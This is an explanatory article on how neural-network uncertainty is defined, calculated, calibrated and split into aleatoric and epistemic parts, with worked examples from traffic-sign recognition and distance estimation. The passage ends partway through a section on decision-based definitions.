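# Uncertainty in deployed neural networks: how it is classified and managed, and how data quality is checked from collection to evaluation

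## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of known examples. Such networks read X-rays, sort satellite images and detect pedestrians for a car's braking system, and all of them are sometimes wrong. Uncertainty here means the doubt about a particular prediction, including how likely it is to be wrong and why. Researchers try to put a number on that doubt so that people or machines can act on it, for instance by braking early or calling a doctor.

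### From labelled examples to class probabilities

A traffic-sign recogniser, for example, is a network that receives a small camera image of a road sign and names the sign. To build one, engineers collect photographs of signs, and people label each one with the right answer, such as "stop" or "limit 30". These labelled photographs are the training data. During training, a computer feeds them through the network, compares each output with the label, and calculates a penalty (the loss) that grows as the probability the network gives to the right label falls. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

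A large network can more or less memorise its training pictures, so a small penalty on them is weak evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. Engineers therefore hold back a separate set of labelled pictures, the test data, and count the network's errors on those. Deployment data are the pictures the camera takes once the car is on the road, and nobody labels them.

Training is also partly random. The weights start from random values and the network processes the pictures in random order, so two runs on the same data almost never end with the same weights. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that the resulting networks can give different predictions for the same picture.

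A network that picks from a fixed list of classes is a classifier. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, and a formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a picture scores 4 for "limit 30", 2 for "limit 80" and 1 for "stop". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The largest probability, 84.4%, is the network's confidence.

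Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%. A network trained only on cats and dogs must therefore divide all the probability between those two classes, even when the picture shows a hummingbird. If the bird scores 3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the output is 95% cat. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) makes the same point with a cactus and also gives an opposite example, in which a photograph of both a cat and a dog may get 50% for each. The network looks undecided, but it may have detected strong features of both animals, and with a separate yes-or-no output for each it might have given both 90%.

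Examples of neural networks giving wrong answers with high confidence are easy to find. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two from EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier, which mislabelled one picture as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and another as "stone wall" with 88%.

Class probabilities carry some information about uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) lists as a common misconception the idea that an ordinary network cannot express uncertainty at all. An example in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates what softmax can and cannot capture. A network for handwritten digits can learn to split its probability over a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, because those two classes overlap in the training data. It should also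 be uncertain about a picture of clothing, because the picture is unlike anything in that data, but softmax by itself does nothing to lower its confidence.

### Calibration

Judging whether a confidence of 84% can be trusted requires many predictions. Calibration is the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often its predictions are correct. If the sign recogniser gives 1,000 readings at 90% confidence and 900 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If 780 are correct, it is overconfident by 12 percentage points, and if 960 are correct, it is underconfident by 6.

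A well-calibrated model's uncertainty estimates can still be unhelpful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be dry. Similarly, a sign recogniser's confidence can match its accuracy on average but be far off for one rare sign.

Concern about calibration in deep learning goes back largely to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same images. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, is to divide all the raw scores by one number before applying softmax. Engineers choose this number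 using held-out labelled data. Dividing the scores 4, 2 and 1 by two lowers the confidence in "limit 30" from 84% to 63% without changing the order of the classes.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several recent image classifiers are underconfident on familiar data, meaning that their confidence is lower than their accuracy. One of them, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard benchmark of web photographs, with an average gap of 9.4 points between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling cut the gap to 1.6 points. The networks ranked differently on four sets of medical images, so a calibration figure from web photographs is a poor guide to calibration on clinical images.

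### Distribution shift

All of these figures apply only if the pictures in use resemble the pictures in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Ordinary changes can cause it. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of plants, which look very different after rain than after a drought.

Suppose the recogniser's test set has 950 pictures in clear weather and 50 in snow, and the network gets 98% of the clear ones and 60% of the snowy ones right. That makes 961 correct answers out of 1,000, or about 96%. If the car then spends a winter in the mountains, where half the signs have snow on them, accuracy drops to 79%, although the network's weights haven't changed. Average confidence may well dip a little in the snow, but if it stays near 96%, a network that was very well calibrated on the test set is now overconfident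 by 17 points.

The effect of real dataset shift on calibration varies a good deal. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new mammography scanner or a different staining protocol for tissue samples. Methods that improved calibration on the shifted data often worsened it on the unshifted data. Hekler and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-V2, a shifted version of the benchmark. The calibration gap grew by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks but shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones, because the newer ones had started out underconfident and shift raises confidence relative to accuracy.

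Recalibrating beforehand does not solve the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on satellite images and found that it barely changed the calibration gap under heavy cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after), because its single parameter was fitted to clear images and contained no information about clouds. Hekler and colleagues found that, under the most severe image corruptions, the same method made the calibration of one network, EVA, worse by 3.4 points.

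### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the hummingbird is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty about the stroke between 1 and 7 is called aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the difference with the example of a weather forecaster, which they borrow from the computer scientists Kull and Flach. She may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or her best estimate may be 20% and she may be quite unsure of it because she has little data.

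Suppose a forecaster has records of 2,000 days like tomorrow in her home town, and it rained on 1,000 of them. The true rate of rain is almost certainly between 48% and 52%, but she cannot say whether it will rain tomorrow, and another thousand records would hardly help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that the outcome varies even when the inputs are fully known. Now suppose she moves to a town where she has records of only ten such days, with rain on two. She estimates a 20% chance of rain, but with so few records, the true rate could plausibly be 3% or 55%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more records would reduce.

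Someone who speaks no Swahili would put 50% on each answer if asked whether a coin will land heads or tails, or whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would settle only the second question.

### Where the words come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The ambiguity behind these terms is as old as the mathematics of probability. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, reviews the philosopher Ian Hacking's account, in which the modern concept of probability took shape around 1660 and has since meant both a degree of belief and a frequency in the world. In her example, a 70% chance of rain may mean that the meteorologists are 70% certain, or that it rained on 70% of similar days. The official meaning is closer to the second, but people switch between the two without noticing.

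Engineers turned the ambiguity into a practical distinction. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American underground store for nuclear waste, separated the chance events that might disturb the site over 10,000 years from uncertainty about the inputs to their models. Earthquake specialists wanted to make the same separation, but a panel of the US National Research Council had doubts. An analyst can model future earthquakes as random events spread over a region, or as the result of particular faults whose number and position are unknown. The panel noted in *Treatment of Uncertainty* that both models give about the same average hazard, but that far more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the model with faults.

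In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made the labels depend on the modeller. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (the engineers' form of "aleatoric") if not. *It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti in treating all uncertainty, including chance, as personal.

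Machine learning adopted the terms aleatoric and epistemic in the 2010s. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model that enough data would remove. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023), this use of "epistemic" is narrower than the earlier one. Engineers had counted expert judgement, additional measurements and the right type of model as knowledge that could reduce epistemic uncertainty. Deep learning researchers tend to assume that the network is flexible enough to fit the truth, so they treat only the weights as uncertain and more training pictures as the remedy. The difference matters for a sign recogniser whose camera is too coarse to resolve the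 digits, because a better camera will help but more pictures from the same one will not.

### What a user should do about each kind

A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can kill or injure someone or do serious damage. The same network can have both safety-critical and harmless uses. If a sign recogniser mistakes a 30 for an 80 while sorting holiday photographs, no one is hurt. In a car that sets its own speed, the same mistake outside a school is dangerous, and there may be no time for anyone to correct it. For such cases, Guo and colleagues wrote that a car should rely more on its other sensors if the network cannot confidently tell whether there is an obstacle ahead.

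Suppose the recogniser twice returns 60% for "limit 80" and 40% for "limit 30". The first time, mud covers the left digit of an ordinary sign. The digit is missing from the picture, so further training on such pictures will not recover it. The car can still act sensibly on the odds. Driving at 30 where 80 is allowed wastes a little time, but driving at 80 where the limit is 30 may kill someone, so 30 is the better choice even though 80 is the more likely reading. The car can also look for a better input, such as the next camera frame from a different angle or a speed limit stored in a map.

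The second time, the picture is sharp, but the sign has a new design introduced after the engineers collected their data. Another frame won't help, because the sign will be just as unfamiliar. The 60% is itself unreliable here, so it is a poor basis for weighing the consequences of each action. The car should fall back on the map or the driver, and the engineers should photograph the new sign, label it and retrain the network. There is some evidence for treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random ones, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

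The distinction does not matter to every decision. The National Research Council panel observed that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is all aleatory, and after it has landed out of sight, when the uncertainty is all epistemic. A car that had to choose a speed immediately, without a map, a driver or a second look, would be in the same position. The kind of uncertainty matters once someone can wait, refuse or find out more. Most operators can do at least one of these, but the recogniser gave them 60% for both the muddy sign and the new one, and they cannot tell from that figure alone which to do.

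## How are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty defined and calculated?

A single set of class probabilities mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Engineers estimate each separately by comparing several predictions for the same image, training a network to output more than class probabilities, or measuring how far the image is from the training data.

### The definitions

Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$, the variance of the true value $Y$ among all situations that produce the same input $x$. Variance is the average squared difference from the mean. If a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera picture, $x$ is the picture and $Y$ is the true distance. If a blurry picture comes equally often from cars at 18 and 22 metres, the mean is 20 metres and the variance is 4 square metres. The best possible network would answer 20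 metres and still be wrong by 2 metres every time. All other uncertainty about the prediction counts as epistemic.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the input contains. The result of throwing a fair die is purely random to someone who records nothing about the throw, but a full set of physical measurements would determine the result and leave no aleatoric uncertainty. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra measurements make the model harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises unless the engineers also collect more data.

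Epistemic uncertainty has two parts. Estimation uncertainty concerns the parameters: a limited set of training pictures does not determine the best weights exactly. Model uncertainty concerns the form of the model, which may be unable to represent the true relationship whatever its weights. Both parts appear in a classical formula for the average squared error of a prediction $\hat{y}$, where the average runs over outcomes and over all the training sets $\mathcal{D}$ that the engineers might have collected:

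$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\hat{y})^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat{y}) + \mathrm{bias}^2$$

Suppose engineers train the network repeatedly on different sets of pictures, and half of the resulting networks answer 22 metres for the blurry picture while the other half answer 24. Their mean answer is 23, which is 3 metres too far, so the squared bias is 9. The variance of their answers is 1. Adding the noise variance of 4 gives an average squared error of 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. Training on more pictures would reduce the variance of the answers, but the squared bias would remain as long as the model had the wrong form, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.

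The engineers can observe the 1 by comparing networks, but to calculate the 9 they would need to know the true mean of 20 metres, which they generally don't with real data. Most methods therefore measure only estimation uncertainty.

Measured epistemic uncertainty depends on the form of the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a classifier that separates two classes by drawing a rectangle around one of them. If only upright rectangles are allowed, every rectangle that fits the training data may put a new point in the same class. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, some that fit the data may put the point in the other class, which raises the epistemic uncertainty even though the data are the same.

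### Splitting the entropy

Averaging predictions hides epistemic uncertainty. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, the probability of heads is 50% both when a coin is known to be fair and when every possible bias is equally likely. The two cases differ only in the spread of possible biases, so calculating epistemic uncertainty requires the individual predictions as well as their average.

For classifiers, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

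$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and the maximum for two classes is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats.

Suppose $M$ networks classify the same picture, and network $m$ outputs the probabilities $p_m$. Their average is $\bar{p}$, and its entropy $H(\bar{p})$ is the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the single predictions, because it is the doubt that would remain if someone revealed which network was right. The epistemic part is the difference:

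$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) derives the split from the definition of mutual information as the reduction in the outcome's entropy that comes from knowing the weights. In principle the averages run over every plausible setting of the weights, but in practice a handful of networks is used to approximate them.

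A little algebra shows why the difference measures disagreement. Since $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_m$, its entropy equals $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \ln \bar{p}_c$. Subtracting the average entropy leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \ln \frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar{p}_c}$$

This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the networks' average prediction. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when all the networks give identical probabilities.

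Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to "limit 30" and "limit 80". One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both networks predict (0.5, 0.5) instead, the total is still 0.693, but all of it is aleatoric. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses and the second to doctors who all say they are too unsure to make one.

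A single network cannot provide this information because the average prediction is just the network's own prediction, so the subtraction always gives zero. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) points this out for its one-network baseline.

### The variance version

The same split works with variance. Count the outcome as 1 if the sign is "limit 30" and 0 if it is not, and let $p$ be a network's probability for "limit 30". The variance of such a yes-or-no outcome is $p(1-p)$. Averaged over the networks, it gives the aleatoric part, and the variance of $p$ between the networks gives the epistemic part:

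$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \mathrm{Var}_m(p_m)$$

| Two networks' predictions | Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Variance | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

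With more than two classes, this calculation gives a separate figure for each class. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) treats each figure as that class's contribution to epistemic uncertainty, which helps when confusing some classes is more dangerous than confusing others.

For numerical predictions such as distances, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. The aleatoric part is the average of the noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means. If one network estimates 20 metres with a noise variance of 1 and another estimates 24 metres with a noise variance of 3, the aleatoric part is 2, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 6. The corresponding standard deviations, which are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.4 metres, do not add up in this way.

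Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove that the entropy and variance splits are two cases of one identity. A logarithmic penalty for wrong predictions gives the entropy split, and a squared penalty gives the variance split. The choice of penalty affects the numbers most when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If two networks put the probability of a class at 2% and 10%, the variance between them is 0.0016, the same as if they put it at 46% and 54%. But the mutual information is 0.015 nats in the first case and 0.003 in the second, so an alarm based on entropy is much more sensitive to disagreement about rare events than one based on variance.

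Epistemic variance can also be zero when networks disagree. Suppose one network predicts that a cyclist will swerve 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right, with equal probability, and another predicts that the cyclist will ride straight on. Both predictions have the same mean, so the epistemic variance is zero. Mutual information compares the whole distributions, so it detects the disagreement, which is why *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) splits uncertainty by entropy as well as by variance.

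Neither version compares the networks' predictions with reality. If every network gives the hummingbird from the cats-and-dogs example a 95% probability of being a cat, the calculated epistemic uncertainty is zero. Alamri and colleagues have a separate term, grounding, for the gap between the average prediction and the true probabilities, but calculating it for a new picture requires already knowing those probabilities. They also avoid calling the disagreement term "epistemic" because the formula doesn't guarantee that more data would reduce it.

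### Where the predictions come from

The formulas need several predictions, or a substitute for them, and the methods differ mainly in how they produce these. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) compares the computing resources each method uses, given here as multiples of what one ordinary network uses, and rates how well each method detects unfamiliar inputs.

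| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Detecting unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ | $M$ | High |
| Dropout at test time, $S$ passes | 1 | $S$ | Medium |
| Bayesian network, variational | 2 | $S$ | Medium |
| Bayesian network, sampled | High | $S$ | Medium |
| Evidential and related networks | 1 | 1 | Medium to high |
| Distance from the training data | 1, plus extra fitting | 1 | High |

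The ratings are a rough guide because they come from studies that used different networks and datasets. "High" means about as good as a deep ensemble, so the ensemble's own rating is high by definition.

**Deep ensembles.** Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and apply the formulas above to their outputs. Five networks are common, and adding more helps little. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the method's success to training having many good solutions, with different starting weights tending to lead to different ones. The networks' outputs are therefore similar for familiar pictures and often differ for strange ones. In several independent benchmarks, deep ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods, though by less when the single networks are well calibrated.

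The uncertainty an ensemble measures depends on how its members are trained. If they all train on the same pictures, their disagreement comes only from the randomness of training. It leaves out the uncertainty due to having collected these pictures rather than others, which Alamri and colleagues treat as a separate component. Training each network on a different random resample of the data captures some of that component. Heiss and colleagues report that experts give conflicting advice about resampling, and that routine settings such as the learning rate also change how much the networks disagree. Engineers rarely choose those settings with this effect in mind, so an ensemble's raw estimate of epistemic uncertainty may well be too high or too low.

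Ensembles that need fewer computing resources share most of their weights between members. In BatchEnsemble, for example, each member has only a small adjustment to a common set of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that BatchEnsemble's members behave almost identically, so their predictions show little disagreement.

During training, dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on at test time, when the trained network is used. The network processes the same picture perhaps 30 times, with different units switched off each time, and the 30 outputs serve as the set of predictions. This is easy to add to any network trained with dropout. However, the outputs all come from variations of one trained network, and they tend to disagree too little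 on pictures far from the training data. The size of the uncertainty also depends on the share of units switched off, which engineers usually set for other reasons.

**Bayesian networks.** A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Engineers start from a prior $p(w)$, which describes plausible weights before training, and use the data to turn it into a posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. The prediction is an average over all possible weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

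$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Bayesian inference is the most principled way to express uncertainty about parameters, but nobody can calculate the integral it requires exactly for a network of useful size. Variational methods approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, typically a bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters because every weight has a mean and a spread. Sampling methods (Markov chain Monte Carlo) move through the possible weights and collect plausible settings, which represents the posterior more faithfully but takes a lot of computation.

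The usual variational approximations cover only the region around one solution, so they understate epistemic uncertainty. The Laplace approximation takes less computation. It fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, often in the last layer only. It requires no retraining, but the last-layer version leaves out uncertainty about the weights in earlier layers.

**A second output for noise.** The methods so far are mainly ways to measure epistemic uncertainty. To estimate the aleatoric part for distances and other numerical predictions, Kendall and Gal (2017) gave the network a second output, the noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Nobody labels the pictures with the right variance. The network learns it from the loss, which for normally distributed noise is, apart from a constant,

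$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2(x)$$

If the estimate is wrong by 4 metres, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 8. A variance of 16, the square of the error, gives 1.9, and a variance of 100 gives 2.4. Average loss is therefore lowest when the predicted variance matches the network's typical squared error on such pictures. A high predicted variance also reduces the influence of a noisy example on training.

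The second output adds almost no computation, but it does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so Kendall and Gal combined it with dropout. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) leaves out this output and assumes the same noise for every input in its experiments, so every difference in uncertainty between inputs counts as epistemic. In a car's distance estimator, that assumption would make the extra noise in foggy pictures look like a lack of training data.

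An **evidential network** outputs one positive number per class in one pass, which works like a count of evidence. Together, these numbers define a distribution over the possible class probabilities. For two classes, the output (1, 1) means that any probability of "limit 30" from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, while (50, 50) means that the probability is very likely between 40% and 60%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the epistemic variance is 0.083 for the first and 0.002 for the second.

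The amount of evidence in a picture is hard to learn because the training labels give only the correct class. The scale of the estimated evidence depends heavily on an extra term in the loss, and the basic version of the method tends to be overconfident on inputs very different from the training data. One variant, the prior network, also trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs encountered in use.

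*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops a related approach in which the network assigns belief to groups of classes as well as to single classes. The network need not divide its belief in the group "30 or 80" between the two members, so its output gives each class a range of probabilities. The width of that range measures epistemic uncertainty. With ten classes there are 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and the network has to use a selection of them.

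Some methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from how far a new input lies from the training data. One of them, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, uses a picture's features, the list of numbers a network reduces it to before the last layer. The method records where the features of the training pictures lie, and assigns high epistemic uncertainty to a new picture whose features fall where there are few others. It uses the entropy of the softmax output to measure aleatoric uncertainty. It needs only one pass through the network, which suits a car that has only milliseconds to respond.

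The method works only if unfamiliar pictures also have unfamiliar features. Ordinary training does not ensure this, so engineers constrain the layers to approximately preserve distances, though the results still depend on the network's design and training. Distance is also a different quantity from disagreement. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) observe in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that a classifier with a straight boundary shows little Bayesian uncertainty far from that boundary, no matter how far the input is from the training data.

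### Gradient estimates for large models

Training a large language model five times is rarely affordable, and many such models do not use dropout. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate both kinds of uncertainty from one finished model. They calculate the gradient $g$, a list of numbers that shows how much the probability of the model's answer would change if each weight changed slightly. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights, which describes how uncertain they are and how their uncertainties are related, the epistemic variance is approximately

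$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx g^{\top}\Sigma\, g$$

The matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to calculate. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all weights are equally uncertain and unrelated, which reduces the formula to the sum of the squared gradient values, up to an unknown constant. The aleatoric part, $p(1-p)$, comes directly from the model's output.

The assumption is crude, but developers of large models seldom release their training data, so the alternative is to estimate the matrix from substitute data. In a test with a smaller text classifier, substitute data from one group of topics made the model look too certain about those topics. The assumption reproduced the ranking from a fuller calculation better than any single-topic substitute did (rank correlation of 0.979, against 0.920 to 0.962).

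On small classification problems, where the researchers could sample the posterior thoroughly, the rank correlation between their epistemic estimates and the sampled ones ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. They then tested whether uncertainty could separate right from wrong answers in four language models. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates together scored 0.63, while asking the model to judge its own answer scored 0.55. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, self-judgement scored 0.69, the two estimates together 0.61, and the epistemic estimate alone 0.52.

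The method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives, but these scores are too low to rely on for a single answer, and Grünefeld and colleagues advise against it. The unknown constant does not affect the ranking of one model's answers, but it rules out comparison between models. It also puts the aleatoric and epistemic figures on different scales, so they cannot be compared to find which kind dominates.

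### Calibrating both kinds together

An ensemble can overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty at the same time, and temperature scaling, with its single number, cannot correct both. Heiss and colleagues' method, JUCAL, uses two. If $f_m$ is the list of raw scores from network $m$ and $\bar{f}$ is the average list, the calibrated prediction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar{f} + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

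The constant $c_1$ is a temperature for every network, and $c_2$ scales the differences between the networks. If two networks both assign "limit 30" a probability of 90%, setting $c_1$ to 2 lowers both to 75%, but changing $c_2$ has no effect because the networks agree. If one assigns 90% and the other 50%, setting $c_2$ to 2 moves them to 96% and 25%, and their average falls from 70% to 61%. A computer tries many pairs of values for the constants and keeps the pair with the lowest loss on held-out labelled data.

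Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models for six text classification tasks, using both the full training set and a tenth of it for each task. JUCAL cut the loss by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods. The ensembles also needed to list up to 20% fewer classes to include the right answer at a fixed rate, which was 99% for most datasets. On most datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than fifty with temperature scaling and needed about a tenth of the computation to run. Calibration took a few minutes on ordinary processors, whereas training the models had taken 3,800 hours on graphics processors.

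Comparing the two training-set sizes also tests the definitions, since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. With ensembles of fifty, estimated epistemic uncertainty was lower for the larger training set in all six tasks, and with ensembles of five it was lower in five of the six. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent trend. Heiss and colleagues caution that the magnitudes of these estimates are still hard to interpret across datasets and ensembles, so an engineer cannot yet tell from an epistemic value how much another thousand labelled examples would help.

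## Can the two kinds be told apart in practice?

The formulas that split uncertainty always return an aleatoric figure and an epistemic one, but these figures may not measure what they are supposed to. An operator choosing between more training data and a better camera needs them to. Critics object that the definitions contradict each other and that the two estimates barely differ in practice.

### Conflicting definitions

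Suppose that after training, only two versions of the sign recogniser still fit the data. For one picture, one version gives "limit 30" a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci use an abstract form of this case in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) to show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. It is at its maximum here if it means the disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that still fit the data, because training has ruled out all but two. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues proposed rules that follow the second definition in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023). Under their rules, epistemic uncertainty is greatest when every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible.

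The entropy split ranks these cases in the opposite order. With two contradictory models, the total is 0.693 nats, all of it epistemic. When every probability is equally plausible, the total is again 0.693, but the individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.5, so the epistemic part is only 0.193.

Each ranking suits a different purpose. A single labelled example would show which of the two contradictory models is right, but someone who finds every probability plausible would learn little from one label and might need hundreds. The entropy formula measures how much the next label would teach, while Wimmer's rules come closer to describing how much is left to learn. Methods that measure distance from the training data cannot be applied to this example unless we know how many training pictures resemble the new one.

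Researchers have a similar dispute about aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example of a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, the average squared error of 14 consisted of 4 from noise, 1 from limited data and 9 from bias. If the bias comes from a model of the wrong form, more data will not remove it, so researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains with unlimited data count it as aleatoric, for a total of 13. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic because engineers could choose a more flexible model, which leaves only the 4 from noise as aleatoric. A manager might cancel the project if told that 93% of the error is irreducible, but might well pay for a better model if told the figure is 29%.

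Better wording cannot resolve the conflict. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification can make epistemic uncertainty equal to both the mutual information and the part of the uncertainty that disappears with more training data. The proof relies on a fact that cannot be learned from the usual data. Suppose a government has tossed a coin to decide whether a new symbol means 30 or 80, and the symbol does not yet appear on any road where the engineers take pictures. Two models remain, one for each meaning. They disagree completely, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats and the aleatoric part is zero. More pictures from the same roads would not change the mutual information, but checking the highway code would reduce it to zero. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on both the uncertainty itself and the information someone can get.

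This result fits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the labels reflect what a modeller intends to reduce, and that the same physical quantity can get either one. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum whose starting angle is uncertain. If the angle is fixed but poorly measured, the uncertainty is epistemic, because a better sensor would reduce it. If a person releases the pendulum by hand, slightly differently each time, and the model treats the angle as a random draw, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Both labels can be correct, so a reader who sees "aleatoric" in someone else's analysis needs to know what its author treated as fixed.

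### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two words cannot cover all the quantities that researchers want to talk about. They recommend starting from the decision that someone has to make. Let $a$ be an action, $z$ the unknown truth and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss, which is the cost of taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. If $p$ describes the current beliefs about $z$, the uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action:

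$$h[p] = \min_a \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\ell(a,z)\right]$$

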